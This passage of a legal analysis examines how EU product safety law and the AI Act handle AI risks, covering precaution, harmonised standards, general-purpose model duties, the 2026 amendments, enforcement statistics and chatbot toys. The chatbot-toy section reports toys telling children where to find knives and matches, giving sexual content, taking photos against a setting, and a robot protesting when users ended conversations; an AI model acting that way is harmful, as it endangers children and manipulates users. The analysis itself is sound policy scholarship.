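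That analysis is open to challenge, because the 2023 Regulation exempts products "subject to specific requirements" of harmonisation legislation from its manufacturers' duties. The AI Act appears to be such legislation, since its definition of the CE marking refers to "other" harmonisation legislation. The companion's maker could argue that the transparency duty is a specific requirement, which would exempt the maker from the risk analysis under the 2023 Regulation. The general safety requirement would still apply, because telling users that they are talking to a machine does not address the risk of self-harm. Recital 166 counts against the maker's argument, since the safety net it describes would lose much of its value if the argument succeeded, but a recital cannot override an article. An app that is not tied to a particular device may also fall outside the recital, because it may not be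 "related to" a product.

The AI Act has no precaution clause, but EU courts have upheld precautionary measures, including the ban on British beef, under other laws that lacked one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws on this case law to argue that the principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could cause irreversible damage. An authority applying Article 82 could plausibly make a similar argument. For consumer products outside the high-risk category, the authority does not need to, because product safety law contains a precaution clause.

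### Does product safety law suit AI?

The most persistent criticism of the Act is that its drafters used product safety tools to protect fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) argue that this combination can fail if it ignores structural differences between the two legal traditions. In the abstract of an earlier version, they warn that the Act may deliver too little of both product safety and fundamental rights protection (Almada and Petit).

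A toaster maker can accept a tiny residual risk of fire because the risk is small for everyone and toasters are useful. But if hiring software rejects one applicant in a thousand because of her ethnicity, the low rate does not make that rejection lawful. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act contains no individual right of redress, because its institutions oversee products on a market and do not hear cases about rights. The rejected applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority and sometimes demand an explanation of the decision, but she would need other laws to get compensation.

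There are two decent replies. One is that those other laws, including data protection and equality law, remain in force, so the Act does not have to do everything. Oxford Law Blogs makes the related point that the Act is easier to understand as a way to coordinate the regulators of 27 countries than as a charter of rights. The other reply comes from Gasiola and colleagues, who think risk and rights can be reconciled. In their reading, the Act first weighs the possible harm to rights against a system's purpose, then weighs the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. They favour assessing severity before probability, so that a grave violation would not be placed in a low category merely because it is rare. This seems a real improvement on multiplying the two, but, as they say, someone other than the provider needs to set the method.

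Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also objected to who writes the rules. The Act's requirements are broad, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, so in practice providers will follow the standards. The Commission relies mainly on two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Disputes over their standards for trampolines and children's chemistry sets are mostly technical, but whoever writes a standard on bias in hiring software has to decide how much unequal treatment is tolerable. Consumer groups can rarely afford to take part, the European Parliament has no veto, and the finished standards cost money to read. Kaminski and Selbst call the result a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and soft technical standards within.

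*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) accepts that standards for rights are not self-evident, and suggests that directly involving everyone affected could make them legitimate. That may be true, but the paper does not explain who would pay for this involvement. The law offers a more modest safeguard. Article 79 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "shortcomings in the harmonised standards" among the causes that authorities must report, and Article 82 lets them act against a high-risk system that meets every standard, so a bad standard protects a company only until an authority notices the problem.

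Critics of precaution make the opposite objection. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that applying the precautionary principle to AI would keep useful products off the market. The OECD's *The PP and innovation*, a chapter on energy policy, reports a similar complaint that the principle can paralyse decision-makers, especially when they use it for high-level yes-or-no decisions. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, is more sympathetic to the Act. He supports risk-based regulation but argues that important provisions of the Act aren't really based on risk, and thinks the Commission can fix this when it implements the law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, supported his research.

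This objection is weak for most consumer AI, because the AI Act requires no approval before sale and the 2023 Regulation requires only an internal risk analysis. It is stronger against Annex III, under which a company with harmless hiring software must either meet the full requirements or defend its decision to opt out. Under the Commission's 2000 guidance, authorities should compare the costs and benefits of a precautionary measure, but the AI Act's legislators made that comparison once for a whole category.

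*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) replies to the critics by arguing that risk-based rules can encourage technical breakthroughs if companies can also use regulatory sandboxes, where they develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Gulotta, in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, wants the precautionary principle to guide innovation as well as the interpretation of law. But Maior sees official opinion shifting since early 2025 from the risks of AI towards its benefits. Evidence won't settle the debate soon, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026.

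### General-purpose AI models

Under product safety law, a product is assessed according to what it is for. Someone assessing a ladder, for example, tests how it holds up when people climb it, including carelessly. But the same general-purpose AI model might be used to summarise contracts and to discuss medication, in products made by companies its developer has never heard of.

The 2021 proposal did not fit such models well. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrated the problem with GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI offered to other developers. The draft required chatbots to disclose that they were machines. If someone used GPT-3 to write social media posts, it was unclear whether the duty fell on OpenAI or the user, or how a raw model could comply. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) likewise say that these models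 received separate rules because requirements built around a specific purpose did not cover them.

The solution was to regulate the model separately from the systems that contain it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that GPT-4 already qualified. If a company builds a model into a high-risk system, the system must also meet the ordinary high-risk requirements.

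JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission, rather than national authorities, has exclusive jurisdiction over these rules and acts through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.

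Article 93 contains the tools that come from product safety. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These requests are effectively binding, since a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can turn any commitments the provider offers into binding obligations.

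The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk once an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This is close to the test in Pfizer, where the authorities needed more than a hypothesis but less than proof. Oddly, the paragraph on withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", although proportionality would surely require the Commission to show at least a serious and substantiated concern before it took a model off the market.

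The Act defines recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. If the model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can switch it off, which is faster and more complete than recalling a physical product. But this would also disable every product that depends on the model, including safe ones. If the provider has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have a copy and the provider cannot get them back. Action on such a model is fully effective only before release, when there is the least evidence of harm.

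## The 2026 amendments to the AI Act and the enforcement of product safety rules

The AI Act's requirements for hiring software and the other uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ("the amending Regulation") postponed them. It is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. It also redefined safety components and removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable requirements. Until the postponed rules apply, authorities have to deal with dangerous AI products mainly under older laws.

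### Later dates for high-risk systems

The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The transparency duty for chatbots was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026.

The legislators postponed the date mainly because the harmonised standards were late. The Commission had originally asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by the end of April 2025. Without them, a provider has to work out for itself what counts as accurate or robust enough, and it can't rely on the presumption of conformity. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. The legislators concluded in the recitals that keeping the original date would have raised costs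 too much.

The recitals make only half of the comparison that the Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution calls for. They describe the burden on companies and state that the level of protection will not fall, but they do not estimate the harm that high-risk systems might do during the extra months. In the legislators' defence, requirements that no authority is ready to check would not have protected people much. The new dates are also fixed, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late again.

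The delay will let some systems avoid the requirements even after the new dates. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, selling one unit before then is enough to exempt all later units of the same type and model. A company that launches exam-grading software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most software changes often, so many exemptions will probably not last. But the rule gives companies a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

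The amending Regulation tightened the Act in one respect, by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Foreseeable misuse and adequate safeguards are familiar ideas from product safety law. Like several of the Act's original bans, though, this one addresses a well-known harm, so it is not really precautionary.

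### What still counts as a safety component

AI built into a regulated product is usually high-risk only if it is a safety component. The legislators thought the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and might cover too much. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.

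This narrows the category less than it seems to, because Article 6(1b) brings back any AI system whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety". An AI system that adjusts a gas boiler to save fuel is still a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide into the kitchen. A system that only shortens the wait for a lift is not a safety component.

Classification is harder when nobody knows whether a failure would hurt anyone. "Would endanger" is a stricter test than "could endanger", and the provider is the first to apply it. A provider with little data can honestly conclude that the danger is unproven and treat its system as ordinary software. The precautionary principle is meant for this kind of doubt, but no clause in the AI Act requires anyone to consider the principle when classifying a system.

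Under Article 6(1c), if a product needs an outside assessment only because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as radio interference, that requirement also doesn't make the AI inside it high-risk. This makes the AI in an ordinary Wi-Fi gadget even less likely to fall under the high-risk requirements.

### Machinery moves to its own law

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law. The amending Regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

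The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation of 2023 through a delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself but that Parliament or the Council can block. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that the change is meant to spare a manufacturer from assessing an anti-collision system under the AI Act and then assessing the whole machine again under machinery law. EUROGIP also notes that the Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive only on 20 January 2027, so the directive still governs new machines in December 2026.

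Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the move on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver has to brake by hand. Afterwards, there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act would have required testing and traceability, whereas nobody yet knows how much of this the delegated act will preserve. Manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act during the transition, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

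Part of this objection is overstated. The high-risk requirements had not begun to apply to machines, so workers have not lost a protection they already had. If the Commission meets its deadline, AI in forklifts will come under such requirements no later than AI in lifts. The Machinery Regulation itself also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, and it requires control systems of that kind to record data about their safety decisions for the authorities.

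Two other parts are stronger. Ståhl and Romani write that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and recital 37 of the amending Regulation supports this by listing three provisions that let companies combine their assessments. The delegated act may also leave out Article 26, under which employers must inform workers before using a high-risk AI system at work. The delegated act has to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but Article 26 is not on that list. General workplace safety law requires employers to inform workers about risks, but it was not written with AI in mind.

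The Commission could limit the AI Act's requirements in other sectors where product laws in Section A already protect people as well as the Act does. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### Which law covers the gap

The table shows where some typical products stand in December 2026.

| AI product | Main law on its safety now | High-risk requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software for employers | No product safety law | From 2 December 2027 |
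| System that stops lift doors closing on people | Lifts Directive | From 2 August 2028 |
| System that only shortens the wait for a lift | Lifts Directive | None |
| Emergency braking in a warehouse forklift | 2006 Machinery Directive | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| Obstacle detection in a home robot mower | 2006 Machinery Directive, with the 2023 Regulation for other risks | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
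| Chatbot in a children's toy | 2009 Toy Safety Directive, with the 2023 Regulation for other risks | From 2 August 2028, if it qualifies |

For consumer products, the 2023 Regulation fills part of the gap. Only more specific laws displace it, and requirements that do not yet apply can hardly do that, so it probably covers slightly more now than it will in 2028. But it does not give authorities the test results and logs that the AI Act would have required, and it does not cover biased decisions, which are not a matter of safety.

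The 2023 Regulation covers only consumer products, so it fills none of the gap for machines used only at work, such as warehouse forklifts. It would probably cover a small digger that hire shops rent to homeowners, even if the maker intended it for builders. A forklift must still meet the general safety requirements of machinery law, and authorities can order it off the market if it is dangerous, but they could not rely on the 2023 Regulation's precaution clause to do so.

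### How authorities enforce the general rules

The safety net depends on authorities finding dangerous products, and they check very few. Ashton's *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that they checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024. That is about 46,000 products across the EU, in a year when 4.6 billion low-value parcels arrived from abroad. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 two years earlier, because the number of shipments grew quickly.

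National authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022. Cosmetics accounted for 36% of them and toys for 16%. In a joint operation in spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. More than half broke the rules, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous. The operation targeted products that authorities already suspected, so its results do not describe the market as a whole.

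The Commission and national authorities also run an annual sweep of online listings. The 2026 sweep covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Only 58% of the listings identified the product, its manufacturer and a responsible person in the EU. Authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about the rest. The share of marketplaces that had registered with Safety Gate and named a contact for authorities rose to 91%, from 53% a year earlier.

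The sweep checked the information in listings, not the safety of the products, and it was not about AI. The missing details still matter for AI products, because an authority cannot request a risk analysis or a software fix from a manufacturer it cannot identify.

Automated searches have a similar limit. The European Commission (2026) reports that its web crawler scanned over 1.6 million websites in 2025 and found more than 20,800 offers of products already listed in Safety Gate. The crawler is useful once an authority has issued an alert about a product, but it cannot detect unreported problems, such as a talking toy bear that gives bad advice.

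### Chatbot toys

Toys with built-in chatbots are the clearest real case so far. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, first included AI toys in its annual toy tests in 2025. A teddy bear called Kumma told the group's testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual practices in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, temporarily suspended sales.

Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the group's 2026 tests again found toys that gave sexually explicit information or potentially dangerous advice. One toy took photographs even though the testers had switched on a setting meant to prevent this. There was some improvement in a robot called Miko 3, which protested less often than before when testers ended a conversation and had a chatbot that could be turned off.

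British findings are similar. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on a plush rabbit for toddlers that gave sexualised answers. It was one of at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Later that month, 52 members of the British Parliament called for such toys to be taken off sale until they are proven safe (Mortimer, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, 2026). The headline example, a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony, is weaker evidence than the rabbit because the tester supplied the words.

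These tests show that the failures happen, but testers look for failures, so the results do not show how often they happen in ordinary play. Authorities therefore face much the same situation as with the voice companion, except that the users are small children.

Existing EU law allows authorities to act against such toys. The Toy Safety Directive of 2009 requires that toys not endanger children's safety or health in foreseeable use. Its detailed requirements cover hazards such as small parts, flammability and chemicals, but not conversation, so the 2023 Regulation can apply to what a toy says. An authority may not need the 2023 Regulation to invoke precaution, because Article 39 of the directive requires authorities to take due account of the precautionary principle when they act against toys. A new Toy Safety Regulation will replace the directive in August 2030 and will require makers of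 digital toys to consider children's mental health.

A chatbot toy might also be high-risk under the AI Act. Toy law requires an outside body to examine a toy if harmonised standards don't cover all the relevant safety requirements, which is arguably true of a toy that holds conversations. The chatbot would also have to be a safety component, and its maker would almost certainly say it is entertainment. An authority could reply that it is one, because a chatbot that tells a five-year-old how to light a match has malfunctioned in a way that endangers health and safety. Either way, the high-risk requirements do not apply until August 2028.

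As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a Safety Gate alert or an EU recall because of what a toy's AI function did, though one could have gone unnoticed among thousands of alerts. The closest precedent is probably the Enox Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch that Iceland reported through the alert system in 2019. Strangers could have used its poorly secured software to locate or contact the child wearing it. The authority ordered a recall because this was possible, and the alert did not depend on anyone having done it. But this was a security fault, not an AI fault, and it was easy to demonstrate. Laboratories can also measure a chemical against a legal limit, but no such limit exists for conversation, which may be one reason why authorities have been slow to act on chatbot toys.

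Amazon, California and New York have moved faster. Giella reports that Amazon removed several brands' chatbot toys after more than 150 organisations and experts wrote to it and eBay on 23 November, and that it now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval first. California has banned certain chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 2027. New York has a five-year ban for children aged 12 and under, starting in February 2027. The state bans cover whole categories of toy, including any that behave well, and last for a fixed term, whereas the Commission's guidance on precaution would tie the length of a ban to progress in the science.

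### The planned European Product Act

The next change to enforcement may come from the European Product Act, the Commission's planned package of revisions to three laws on technical standards, the common framework for product rules and market surveillance. According to Ashton's briefing, the proposals were planned for the third quarter of 2026. The law firm MAAK Law reports that the Commission has since proposed the part on standards. As of early December 2026, the part on market surveillance still appears to be a draft. In September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law, probably the same project, that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement.

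The 2023 Regulation is not one of the three laws under revision, so its precaution clause should stay as it is. The package could still change who applies the clause, because national authorities get their powers over consumer products from the market surveillance law. The Commission has raised the idea of an EU market surveillance authority. France has called for one, and the industry groups Orgalim and BusinessEurope support the idea as long as it does not take over all the work of national authorities. A central body could hire specialists in testing chatbots, a skill few national toy inspectors are likely to have. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, concluded in April 2026 that the problems lie in enforcement rather than in the rules.

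Under the Regulation amending the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces the Act against AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and against AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities generally remain responsible for AI related to regulated products, such as toys. The AI Office can order access to a system, inspect premises and impose fines, but in this role it enforces only the AI Act. If a general chatbot from a large developer gave dangerous advice, the AI Office could check whether the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine, but a national authority would have to decide under the 2023 Regulation whether it was safe. A national authority that asks the AI Office to investigate a breach of the AI Act may wait up to four months to learn whether the Office will do so.

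A central authority might help most with the machines that the 2023 Regulation does not cover. Orgalim points out that national authorities concentrate on consumer products, and suggests that an EU body could check products meant for businesses, such as warehouse forklifts.
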